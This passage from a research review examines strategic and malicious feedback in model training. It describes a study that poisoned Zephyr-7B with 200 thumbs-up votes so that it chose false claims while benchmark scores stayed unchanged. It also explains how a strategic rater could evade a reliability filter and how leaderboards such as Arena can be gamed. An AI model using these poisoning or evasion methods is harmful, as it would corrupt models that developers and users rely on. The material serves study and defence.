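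Hillel and colleagues put 200 examples of this kind into a training set of 2,000 and filled the rest with ordinary feedback. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using KTO, a method that learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They then asked the model to choose between the true and the false statement, without mentioning a coin.

- For invented animals, it chose the false statement 51 percent of the time, up from 5 percent before training. When the attacker had also added the question "What is a wag?" to the prompts, the figure was 65 percent.
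- For false financial news, such as a 9 percent fall in the S&P 500, it rose from 34 to 80.7 percent.

Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer checking only those would not have noticed.

In this experiment, Hillel and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data while keeping the number of false examples fixed, which the earlier preference-poisoning experiments had not done. With 100 false examples about financial news and 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false headline 73 percent of the time. They conclude that the number of false examples matters more than their share of the data. But the clean data came from a general collection, and they suggest that it did little to counter the false examples because it changed the model in unrelated ways. This matches the earlier example of partisan answers, in which only ratings on the same topic mattered.

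The effect was far weaker when the model had to write its own answers. For invented animals and financial news, it went back to its original answers even when 2,000 of 5,000 training examples were false. With 5,000 false examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16 percent of the time. Insecure code was easier to promote. With the standard 200 examples, 60 percent of the model's programs switched off a security check on internet connections. Hillel and colleagues suspect that rewarding something a model can already do is easier than changing the facts it has learned.

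The training method also made a large difference. Under DPO, the model chose the false statement about invented animals in 11 percent of two-way choices and gave it in 5 percent of free answers. These effects are much smaller than those under KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call them comparable.

A deployed system would probably be harder to influence in this way. One user supplied a tenth of the data in the main experiment, and a company could easily spot hundreds of near-identical requests to flip a coin from one account. The feedback logs were simulated, and Hillel and colleagues could not test the safeguards that commercial developers use. But 200 votes at half a minute each take less than two hours, and a group could spread them over many accounts and vary the wording. The study shows that users can add false claims to a model through ordinary feedback buttons, but not how often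 this would happen in a commercial chatbot.

### Estimating how reliable a user is

Cai and Li propose a way to judge users without test questions. The company generates the two answers with different models, one of which it knows to be better on average. Careful users should choose the better model's answers more than half the time, while users who click at random should choose them half the time.

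Let $\mu$ be the share of comparisons in which a careful user would prefer the stronger model, and let $\eta$ be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. The chance that the user chooses the stronger model is then

$$\tfrac12 + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac12).$$

The company can estimate $\mu$ by having experts judge a few dozen pairs. An algorithm then alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across all users, until the two estimates agree. The company trains only on votes from users who seem attentive enough.

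For example, if $\mu = 0.7$ and half of users are fully careful while the rest click at random, a user who picks the stronger model in 14 of 20 comparisons has an 84 percent probability of being careful. The probability falls to 15 percent for a user who picks it in 10 of 20.

The method is designed to catch careless users, and a strategic user could pass. Suppose someone rates 100 pairs, answers 90 honestly and lies about the 10 that concern a favourite political party. They will choose the stronger model in about 63 of the honest votes. Even if all ten lies favour the weaker model, the method gives a 91 percent probability that the user is careful, and the company keeps all 100 votes. A user who can recognise the stronger model could look even more reliable by choosing it in the other 90 comparisons.

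The filter would work better against a user who only lies. If the lies are unrelated to which model wrote each response, the user will choose each model about half the time and look like a random clicker. But in this example, the user could get past a 50 percent cut-off by casting slightly more honest votes than false ones.

A user who votes carefully can be mistaken for a careless one. Cai and Li's main analysis assumes that the stronger model wins equally often for everyone, but a model that is stronger overall may be worse at the tasks or in the language that a particular user cares about. That user's careful votes would look random. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account, though with grouping the company would need enough votes from each group to tell careful members from careless ones.

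### A public arena that releases its votes

Judging users individually also requires knowing which votes came from the same person. The French government's public arena, compar:IA, deliberately collects very little of this information. Users don't need an account, and the site identifies them only by short-term session numbers. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) explain in *compar:IA* that this protects privacy and makes it easier for people without technical knowledge to take part.

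The site opened in October 2024 because public preference data in French was scarce. By February 2026 it had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with about 89 percent of the data in French. It publishes conversations, votes and reactions to individual messages as open datasets, partly so that developers can use them for RLHF and DPO. The licence doesn't allow training on answers from proprietary models and some other models. In a survey of people who had requested the data, 8 of the 25 respondents said they used it to train models.

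Before publishing conversations, the site uses a language model to find those that contain personal information and removes them, about 5 percent of the total. This protects users' privacy but doesn't check whether they voted sincerely. Termignon and colleagues argue that votes reflect spontaneous engagement because users receive no pay, rankings or badges. But the site has published a weekly Bradley-Terry leaderboard since November 2025, which gives developers a reason to care about the votes, so some voters may have an outside stake. Termignon and colleagues present the leaderboard as indicative and mainly educational, and they report no manipulation.

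Publishing voting data lets outsiders search for suspicious votes, but it can also help attackers plan. In Min and colleagues' most realistic simulation of Arena, an attacker with the full voting history raised a model by an average of five places, compared with three for an attacker who could see only the published ratings.

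## Steering a learner over many rounds

A data provider who deals with the same learner repeatedly can accept a worse outcome now to teach the learner something false that benefits the provider later. This can happen even when honesty would be the provider's best choice in any single round.

### A seller who learns prices

Suppose a seller offers a good for 8 to a buyer who values it at 10. The buyer can only answer yes or no. In a one-off sale, the buyer should say yes and gain a surplus of 2. But suppose the seller returns for a second round, keeping the price at 8 if the buyer said yes and cutting it to 4 if the buyer said no.

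Let $\delta$ be the buyer's discount factor, the value now of a gain of 1 in the next round. Buying in both rounds is worth $2 + 2\delta$. Refusing first and then buying at 4 is worth $6\delta$. Refusing is better if

$$6\delta > 2 + 2\delta, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \delta > \tfrac12.$$

The seller's revenue then falls from 16 to 4. The refusal is a misreport because it suggests that the buyer values the good at less than 8. If that were true, a price cut would make sense, since a buyer who values the good at 5, for example, will never pay 8. But a seller who had committed to charging 8 in both rounds would have sold twice.

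Economists call this problem the ratchet effect. The usual example is a factory manager in a planned economy who holds back output, because beating this year's target would lead the planners to set a higher one next year. The buyer likewise hides a high value to avoid worse terms later.

In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) worked out when a seller can still learn from a strategic buyer. Their example is online advertising, where a website may offer one advertiser thousands of slots a day, often with no rival bidder.

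The usual measure of a learner's performance over many rounds is its regret. This is the total it would have earned by repeating the single action that was best in hindsight, minus what it did earn. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

Low regret doesn't protect the seller here. If a buyer who values the good at 10 refuses every price above 1, the best fixed price in hindsight is 1, and an algorithm that ends up charging 1 has almost no regret. Amin and colleagues therefore define strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer.

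The lowest strategic regret a seller can achieve depends on the buyer's patience. Amin and colleagues measure patience by the sum of the buyer's discount factors over all rounds, which they call the buyer's horizon. It is roughly the number of rounds the buyer cares about. A buyer who values each round at 99 percent of the one before has a horizon of about 100 rounds, even if the selling goes on much longer.

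In their simplest algorithm, the seller starts at the highest possible price, lowers it by a small percentage after each refusal and never raises it. For a million rounds, they recommend a cut of about 0.1 percent. A refusal costs the buyer that round's surplus and lowers later prices only slightly, so an impatient buyer soon starts to buy. The table applies their formula to a buyer with a fixed value.

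| Value of each round relative to the one before | Buyer's horizon | Price when the buyer starts buying, as a share of the buyer's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 99% |
| 0.99 | 100 rounds | 91% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 rounds | 9% |

If the buyer's value varies from round to round, Amin and colleagues recommend that the seller alternate between two kinds of round. In the exploring rounds, the seller tries every price a set number of times, whatever the buyer does. In the other rounds, the seller charges the price that earned the most during exploration. The buyer has no reason to lie in these later rounds because the answers don't affect future prices. The buyer can still gain by lying in the exploring rounds, but lying costs more when there are more of them, because the buyer has to turn down more good offers.

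No pricing algorithm can guarantee that a seller's average loss will shrink toward zero against a fully patient buyer. With prices between 0 and 1, Amin and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is some buyer against whom the strategic regret is at least a twelfth of the buyer's horizon. If the buyer doesn't discount the future, the horizon is the full number of rounds, so the average loss is at least a twelfth per round, however many rounds there are. The seller could still get honest answers by choosing prices at random and ignoring the replies, but could not then use those answers to set prices for the same buyer.

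The algorithms' guaranteed limit on losses is far above the proven lower bound. Over a million rounds with a buyer whose horizon is 100, the simple algorithm may lose about 9 percent of the honest revenue, while the lower bound is less than 0.001 percent of it. The problem disappears if every buyer comes only once, because refusing to buy then lowers the price only for other people.

### Exploiting a no-regret learner

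An opponent can manipulate a learner in a similar way in other repeated games, where the opponent's moves serve as the learner's data. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) compares what the opponent can earn this way with what they could earn by announcing a strategy in advance and sticking to it.

The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the highest average payoff the opponent can get by committing to a possibly random strategy when the other player responds as well as possible. Deng and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, an opponent can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner. Against some no-regret learners, the opponent can do much better.

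The following game is a slightly simplified version of theirs. The opponent chooses the row and the learner chooses the column. Each cell lists the opponent's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but can't achieve this by committing to a strategy. If the opponent commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the opponent loses 2. If the opponent commits to playing Bottom half the time or less, Right gives them an average of at most 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

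Now suppose they play 100 rounds, and the learner starts with Left, then always chooses the column that would have earned it the most in total so far.

1. The opponent plays Top for 50 rounds. The learner plays Left throughout, and the opponent earns nothing. The totals for the three columns are now 5 for Left, −50 for Middle and 0 for Right.
2. The opponent switches to Bottom. Left loses 1 per round, so after five rounds its total is back to 0 and the learner moves to Right.
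3. The opponent keeps playing Bottom for the last 45 rounds and earns 2 in each. Middle would now be the better response, but its total is still negative because of the first 50 rounds, and it reaches 0 only at the very end.

The opponent earns 90, or 0.9 per round, compared with 0 from commitment. The learner earns 0 in total. Always playing Left would have earned it −45 over the 100 rounds, and always playing Middle or always playing Right would have earned it 0, so the learner has no regret.

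The learner did not account for the fact that Right was a poor choice in the particular rounds when it played Right. Swap regret measures this mistake as the extra amount the learner would have earned by replacing every use of one action with another, with a separate replacement allowed for each action. Replacing Right with Middle in the last 45 rounds would have earned 45 more, so the learner's swap regret is 45.

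Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, an opponent can't do better than the Stackelberg value against a learner whose average swap regret shrinks to zero. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the opponent played Top and Bottom in some proportion. If the learner has almost no swap regret, Right must be nearly the best response to that mix. The opponent could have committed to the same mix from the start, so their average in those rounds can't be much above the Stackelberg value. The same argument applies to Left and Middle.

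Ordinary no-regret learning already gives this protection when the learner has only two actions, or when one player's gain is always the other's loss, but it may not in other cases. Several popular algorithms, including multiplicative weights, mostly play the action with the best record, much like the learner in the example. Multiplicative weights gives each action a weight and reduces it according to the action's losses.

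*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) adds that low swap regret is necessary for full protection, because for any learner without it, there is some game in which an opponent gains well beyond the Stackelberg value. There are standard ways to convert a no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. Even then, *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes, the opponent's advantage can take a very long time to disappear, and games with private information or several stages need stronger conditions. According to *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), insisting on no swap regret can also lower the learner's own reward when it plays against another learning algorithm.

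### Misinforming one's own agent

Advertisers often tell a program what a click is worth to them and let it bid on their behalf. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that advertisers often have a reason to lie to their own program about this value, because other advertisers' programs learn from how that program bids.

In one of their examples, given here with larger numbers, two firms sell the same product. The price is 120 minus the total quantity they produce, and each unit costs 60 to make. Each firm tells its own no-regret program its cost, and the programs then choose quantities over many rounds.

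| Cost reported by firm A | Cost reported by firm B | Quantities (A, B) | Price | True profits (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 20, 20 | 80 | 400, 400 |
| 45 | 60 | 30, 15 | 75 | 450, 225 |
| 48 | 48 | 24, 24 | 72 | 288, 288 |

If firm A reports a cost of 45, its program produces more than it should at the true cost. Firm B's program responds by cutting production, which helps firm A more than the lower price hurts it. The lie works as a commitment, because firm A's program will keep production high whatever happens.

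But Firm B can do the same. In the equilibrium between the two owners, both report 48 and earn less than if they had been honest. Kolumbus and Nisan also describe another game, in which misreporting leaves both owners better off.

A companion paper reports that the usual incentives in two kinds of auction reverse when no-regret programs do the bidding. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and people who bid for themselves do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so people bid less than the item is worth to them. With no-regret programs bidding, owners have a reason to misreport their values to the programs in the second-price auction and prefer to report them truthfully in the first-price one. A rule that is strategyproof when people bid directly can therefore lose this property when learning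 programs bid for them.

These results describe what would be profitable in the long run, and Kolumbus and Nisan did not observe any advertisers. An owner would also need to know roughly how the other programs learn. The firm in the example gains from understating its cost only because its rival's program cuts production in response.

A seller can also exploit bidding algorithms. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a seller designs auctions that earn more from some no-regret bidders than the best one-off auction would. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) aims to design bidding algorithms that resist this exploitation.

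### Weighting providers by past accuracy

A learner that gets data from many providers can compare their earlier reports with what happened and give more weight to the providers who were accurate. Providers can then earn influence over the model, and those who want it may misreport to get it.

A crude weighting rule can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a platform gives a forecaster a weight of 1 if their forecast is within 0.2 of the outcome, ½ if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 60 percent can expect a weight of 0.3 if they report 60 percent and 0.6 if they report 80 percent.

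Forecasters minimize their expected squared error by reporting exactly what they believe. But *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that the multiplicative weights algorithm can reward lying even when it scores forecasters by squared error. A forecaster's influence depends on their share of the total weight, which also depends on how much weight the other forecasters lose.

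Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance of rain, and 100 others all report zero. After each round, the learner multiplies every forecaster's weight by 1 minus half their squared error. If it rains, the others lose half their weight, so each unit of weight the first forecaster has left is almost twice as large a share of the total as it would be on a dry day. The forecaster's expected share therefore depends more on accuracy when it rains than when it doesn't, and a report of about 66 percent maximizes it.

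This lie raises the forecaster's expected share only slightly, from 1.29 to 1.31 percent. Learners that run for many rounds also adjust weights more slowly. If the rule subtracted only 2 percent of the squared error instead of half, the best report would be about 50.5 percent.

Freeman and colleagues remove the incentive by measuring each forecaster against the group. Let $\pi_i$ be forecaster $i$'s share of the weight, $\ell_i$ their squared error in this round and $\bar\ell$ the average error of all forecasters, weighted by their shares. The new share is

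$$\pi_i' = \pi_i\big(1 - \eta(\ell_i - \bar\ell)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets how fast shares change. It works like a bet in which each forecaster stakes part of their share on being more accurate than average. The new shares add up to 1 without any rescaling, so a forecaster's expected share falls in a straight line as their expected error rises. The best they can do is to minimise that error by being honest.

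With $K$ forecasters and $T$ rounds, the regret of this rule is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$. For 100 forecasters and 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.04 per round, on a scale where the worst possible forecast has an error of 1. Standard algorithms have a guarantee of the same order for general error measures, but for squared error the best of them have regret that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. Freeman and colleagues also give a rule for a learner that can consult only one forecaster per round. Its regret bound grows as $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ for a standard algorithm that ignores incentives.

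In tests on forecasts from a contest run by the website FiveThirtyEight, the honest rules had almost the same regret as the corresponding standard ones, but more than the best algorithm for squared error. The forecasts already existed, so the tests show that the rules predict well but not that they make people more honest.

The guarantee also applies only to forecasters who care about their influence in the next round. Forecasters who look further ahead might accept less influence now to gain more later, as the buyer does by refusing a good price. Freeman and colleagues identify another rule that gives these forecasters an incentive to report honestly, but they show that its average regret shrinks only in simulations. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) addresses the same problem.

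### Weighting the people who train a language model

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) applies this approach to language models. It extends the method of a 2024 conference paper, *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*. In each round, workers see pairs of answers to factual questions, such as whether a certain road is congested, and report how likely each answer is to be right. The platform takes a weighted average of their reports and trains the model on the result using DPO. It later learns the truth, for example from road sensors, and uses it to update the workers' weights.

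In each round, Hao and Duan multiply each worker's weight by $1 - \alpha\ell_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the worker's average squared error in that round and $\alpha$ is a small number. They prove that workers do best by being honest and that regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. But Freeman and colleagues show that this same multiplicative-weights update can reward lying.

The two results are compatible because the participants want different things. Hao and Duan assume that workers want a large absolute weight, while the forecasters in Freeman and colleagues' model want a large share of the total weight. Absolute weight is the right measure if the platform pays workers in proportion to it. But Hao and Duan also describe the weight as influence, and the platform divides each weight by the total when it combines the reports. A worker who wants to influence the model therefore cares about their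 share and may still gain by exaggerating.

Their criticism of other rules is useful all the same:

- Hedge, a close relative of multiplicative weights, reduces weights exponentially as errors grow. This encourages exaggeration even among workers who care only about absolute weight. At a learning rate of 1, a worker who thinks an answer is 70 percent likely to be right does best by reporting about 81 percent.
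- Methods that estimate the truth from the reports themselves tend to trust whoever agrees with the majority, so workers can gain weight by copying what they expect others to say.
- Taking the median gives a worker with a perfect record no more say than anyone else. If most workers are always wrong, the median will be too, and the average regret never shrinks.

Hao and Duan tested their rule on five simulated workers. Over 500 rounds, the most accurate worker's share of the weight rose from 20 percent to more than 90 percent. When the platform heard from only one worker per round, the most accurate worker's chance of being chosen reached nearly 80 percent after 2,500 rounds. The test was easy because this worker's reports were within 0.1 of the truth and everyone else's were off by at least 0.45.

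They then trained GPT-2 models to say whether a radio channel was busy or idle, using 20 rounds of recorded data. Their rule did better than all the alternatives, and the median came second when every worker reported. They scored each method by how often the trained model was right where the original GPT-2 had been wrong. This score doesn't subtract the cases that training made worse, so it may overstate the improvement.

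The platform's later check of the truth can be imperfect. If it is wrong at most 5 percent of the time, a worker's best report differs from their honest one by at most 5 percentage points. The method doesn't work for matters of taste, because there is no truth to check.

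## Experiments on whether people do this

The theorems and simulations so far describe what a data provider could gain by misreporting. A few experiments have examined what people do when they know a learner is using their answers. Most had participants split money or listen to music, and none had them judge a language model's outputs.

### Turning down money to teach an AI

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, a standard way to study fairness. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30 percent of the total.

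In the first experiment, 213 participants each played the responder for 24 rounds with $10 to split. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and half came from an AI and half from another participant. The researchers told 110 people that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and showed them a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder. The other 103 heard nothing about training and saw no webcam.

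People who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3, which the researchers classed as unfair, than people who did not. They did not reject significantly more of the higher offers. Whether an offer came from the AI or from a person made no clear difference. The paper shows acceptance rates only in graphs, but its test statistics imply a modest difference of roughly 0.36 standard deviations between the two groups' average acceptance rates for unfair offers.

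The participants gave up very little money. At the end, the researchers drew one round at random and paid 5 percent of what the participant had earned in it. Rejecting $3 therefore cost 15 cents if that round was drawn, or about 0.6 cents on average.

Rejecting a low offer could also have been a good investment, because the later session paid 15 percent. Suppose the AI learned which offers a person would accept, and raised a later offer from $3 to $4 because that person had rejected $3 before. The person would gain 15 cents if the later round counted, as much as the earlier rejection could have cost. Buyers use the same tactic when they refuse a good price so that the seller will charge less next time.

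The second experiment tested whether people would do this to benefit others. One group trained an AI that they would meet themselves, another trained an AI that only other participants would meet, and a control group again heard nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and did not differ significantly from each other. Unlike in the first experiment, the training groups also accepted fewer fair offers, mainly because they rejected more offers of $4. According to TRIADS, the institute at Washington University in St. Louis that funded the work, the results were similar when the researchers told participants that nobody in the study would meet the AI.

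People evidently supplied different data when told that it would train a model, but their reasons are less clear. They may have wanted AI to be fair. Treiman and colleagues also suggest that participants who trained an AI for others may have hoped others would do the same for them. The version of the experiment in which nobody would meet the AI counts against this second explanation and makes it harder to tell whom participants thought they were helping.

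The webcam could partly explain the results. A picture of a camera may make people feel watched, and people who feel watched may be keener to appear principled. Since the control group saw no camera, the two experiments cannot separate this effect from the effect of training an AI. The researchers also didn't tell participants how the AI would learn, so everyone had to guess what it would learn from a rejection.

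### Fairness against self-interest

The same researchers reported five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People again rejected more unfair offers when they thought they were training an AI, whether or not they could benefit from it. When the researchers invited participants to play again and told them their responses would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one the first time still behaved differently.

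Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. If so, a developer who suspects people of distorting their answers could not recover their original preferences just by asking them again and promising not to train on the new answers.

The persistence also fits poorly with a purely strategic explanation. A rejection that trains no algorithm only loses the participant money, so a strategic participant would have gone back to accepting. Kool told WashU that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all. The researchers had not asked them about their motives.

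A follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), reversed the AI's role so that fairness conflicted with self-interest. Participants trained an AI that would respond to their own or other people's proposals in a later session. Someone who accepted $2 out of $10 would earn money immediately and teach the AI to accept $2. If they later made an offer to that AI, they could keep $8. Rejecting the $2 would cost them money in both sessions.

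In three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers even though accepting them would have earned more money. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely more on intuition than on calculation when they train AI. The first experiment of 2023 could not show whether selfishness or fairness motivated participants, because both gave them a reason to reject low offers.

Larger sums might change this, since Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake. All the ultimatum experiments come from the same three researchers, although the later ones replicate the main result of the first.

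If people do shape their data to help others, the usual strategyproof rules offer less protection against misreporting. In the heating example, Cal had no reason to misreport under the median rule because he cared only about his own comfort. If he cared only about Ann's, he could report 2 hours instead of 9, and the median would fall from 4 hours to the 2 she wants. The learner would then have a false record of what Cal needs, even though he meant well.

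### Training a music recommender

Listeners who train a recommendation algorithm have a more ordinary goal, which is to hear music they like. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it; the final analysis included 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player always chose songs at random, so participants could not influence which songs came next, and only the instructions differed.

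The researchers told half of the participants at the start that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and told the others that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Before the second session, the researchers also told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. A third group received no information about the weighting.

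- In the second session, people who had been told that likes and dislikes mattered rated an average of 11.7 songs. Those who had been told that listening time mattered rated 6.4, and those who had been told nothing fell in between.
- People who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who did not. They also skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and spent roughly a fifth less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to tell the algorithm more about their tastes.

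People with more to gain also appeared to respond more strongly. Among those who used music recommendation services more than once a week, the prospect of recommendations raised the number of ratings by 4.7, compared with 1.5 among less frequent users. Participants under 35 responded mostly by skipping more songs, while older ones responded mostly by rating more and using the player's other controls.

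Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues argue that this cannot explain everything, because people who expected recommendations also made more use of controls that the instructions never mentioned. People told about listening time gave fewer likes, which their instructions didn't mention either.

One result fits the strategic explanation less well. If people rated more songs only to get better recommendations, telling them that ratings mattered should have had a larger effect on those who were expecting recommendations. The researchers found no strong evidence of this. They suggest that participants already believed, from using services such as Spotify, that likes have the most influence. But some participants may have been trying to help, whether or not they had anything to gain.

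The experiment also can't show that anyone misreported, because a person who clicks "like" on twelve songs instead of six may have enjoyed all twelve and just made more effort to record it. It does show that the amount and type of data people provide depend on what they believe about the learner. A missing like therefore can't safely be treated as a sign of indifference, even if everyone reports honestly.

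### Lies that help the learner

The evidence of false reports comes from a survey at the end of the same study. Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to the algorithms on real platforms or "hide" things from them. Some described plain misreports:

- One person gave a thumbs up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they loved the band and wanted to hear more punk. "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm," they explained.
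- Another withheld likes from songs they enjoyed, to avoid getting too much of the same artist.
- A YouTube user liked videos they disliked and disliked videos they liked, hoping to remain unpredictable.

Others browsed privately, kept several accounts or tried not to let friends search for music on their phones.

The researchers had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47 percent of participants as definitely acting strategically, 28 percent as not doing so and the rest as unclear. The 47 percent figure is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have encouraged people to say yes.

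These misreports are unusual because some of them help the learner. The Blink-182 fan and the platform both want good recommendations. But a thumbs up or down can't show that someone loves a band and dislikes one of its songs, so an honest thumbs down might have stopped the recommendations the fan wanted. Letting people rate the song and the band separately would remove this reason to lie. It would not help with the YouTube user, who doesn't want the platform to know their tastes.

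A platform can't easily tell strategic behavior from sincere behavior in its own records. If people click "like" more often when it tests a new algorithm, they may prefer the new recommendations. Cen and colleagues point out that people may instead like the recommendations less and be clicking more to correct them.

### Comparing training rules

Unlike these experiments, Perote and colleagues' 2015 laboratory study of regression varied the training rule itself to see whether people lie less when lying doesn't benefit them. According to Huang and colleagues, participants misreported more under least squares than under a strategyproof rule for fitting a line.

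This result is in the direction the theory predicts. It suggests that at least some people respond to the incentives a rule creates, which the ultimatum experiments alone would give reason to doubt.

Huang and colleagues report the direction of the difference but not its size, and a designer choosing between rules would need both. In the heating example, the median's squared errors sum to 29 whether or not Cal exaggerates, while the mean's sum to 26 if he is honest and 74 if he exaggerates as much as he needs to. If Ann and Ben are always honest and Cal is either honest or exaggerates by that amount, the strategyproof median has the lower expected error only when the chance that he exaggerates is above about 6 percent.

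### From these tasks to rating a chatbot

A direct test with language models would pay some raters a bonus that depended on how the finished model behaved, and pay others a fixed fee to judge the same pairs of answers. Any difference between the two groups' choices would measure the effect of having a stake in the model's behavior. The existing experiments are only indirect evidence about raters, and some parts of them apply to raters better than others.

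The small payments are less of a weakness than they seem. People in the ultimatum game changed their answers even though it cost them a fraction of a cent. A rater on a fixed fee may lose nothing by choosing the answer they like less, unless somebody checks. Reporting to a computer may also make lying easier. Treiman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were more likely to cheat on a coin-tossing task when they reported to a machine than to a person.

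A bigger difference is how much influence people have, or think they have, over the algorithm. A listener shapes their own recommendations, and a participant told that they are training an AI might think it will learn mainly from them. A rater who realises how little their choices matter among thousands of people's may not bother to change them. But participants who trained an AI that nobody in the study would encounter had even less to gain, and they still changed their behaviour.

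The participants also knew more about how their data would be used than many chatbot users do. In the ultimatum game, they saw a reminder of this in every round. A rater hired to compare answers may well know that the choices train a model, but a user who presses a thumbs up button may not think about it. In the music study, even a slight change in the instructions altered how often people used the thumbs up button.

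Outside the laboratory, some people have steered a learning algorithm for no apparent profit. Treiman and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to produce racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Nobody knows what share of its users took part, so the case is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is, but it shows that people who want to influence a model don't always want to make it fair.

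Motives like these matter most when many people share them. The participants in the ultimatum experiments did not coordinate, yet on average they shifted towards rejecting low offers. If a thousand raters had similar ideas about how a chatbot should behave and adjusted their choices to teach it, their changes would add up instead of cancelling out. The policy could then change noticeably, even though each rater had almost no influence and they had not agreed on a plan.

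## What paid raters have at stake, and what their data can show

Large developers buy ratings from a workforce that ranges from casual contractors to people with science doctorates. According to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), some of OpenAI's projects involve more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, a firm that recruits people to train AI models. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review. Elon Musk's xAI has a large team of raters it calls tutors.

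The work has become more specialised. Metz (2025) explains in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* that Scale AI, a data firm founded in 2016, started with large numbers of people labelling text and images, and later added better-paid contractors with doctorates or nursing degrees. A single expert annotation can cost a developer $100, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). Mercor's chief executive told Reuters that many developers also want to employ raters directly, to keep their data secure.

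### What raters know and how much they supply

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's answers to real users. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, sums up what the user seems to want, and rates and criticises several answers. The contractor doesn't see the username but sometimes sees a summary of what the user has used ChatGPT for. Written guides explain what a good answer looks like. Internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human.

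These raters know which product they are training and how OpenAI wants it to change. It is less clear how much they know about the way OpenAI combines their ratings. They also have some choice of task, which could help a rater who wants to steer answers on a particular topic. But the prompt seems to appear only after the rater has picked the task, so raters may not be able to choose topics very precisely.

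No developer seems to have published the share of its data that one rater supplies. If 10,000 people split a project equally, each would supply 0.01 percent of the ratings. With 500 people, each would supply 0.2 percent. Experts could have far more influence over their own subject. If five cardiologists equally split the answers about heart drugs, each supplies a fifth of the ratings on that topic, however large the project is. Such small groups are more likely when annotations are expensive, because a developer paying $100 for an annotation has good reason not to buy the same one from ten people.

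### Pay, conviction and profession

Pay mostly gives raters a reason to save effort. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* mentions reported rates above $50 an hour on some assignments, but many data workers earn much less. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on U.S. data workers, lists low wages, time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among their complaints.

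Some raters save effort by having a chatbot do the work. One contractor told Cox that colleagues do this "all the time" and that it is the quickest way to lose the job. Another admitted doing so and shared what they said was their termination letter. The resulting ratings reflect a language model's output instead of a person's preferences, although the contractor may not want to change anything about ChatGPT.

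OpenAI's projects use other contractors to catch raters who use AI. These reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and they are instructed not to tell a rater what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide. Style can reveal AI use in a written critique, but when a rater only chooses between two answers there is no writing to check, so a reviewer would have to rely on speed and on patterns across many choices.

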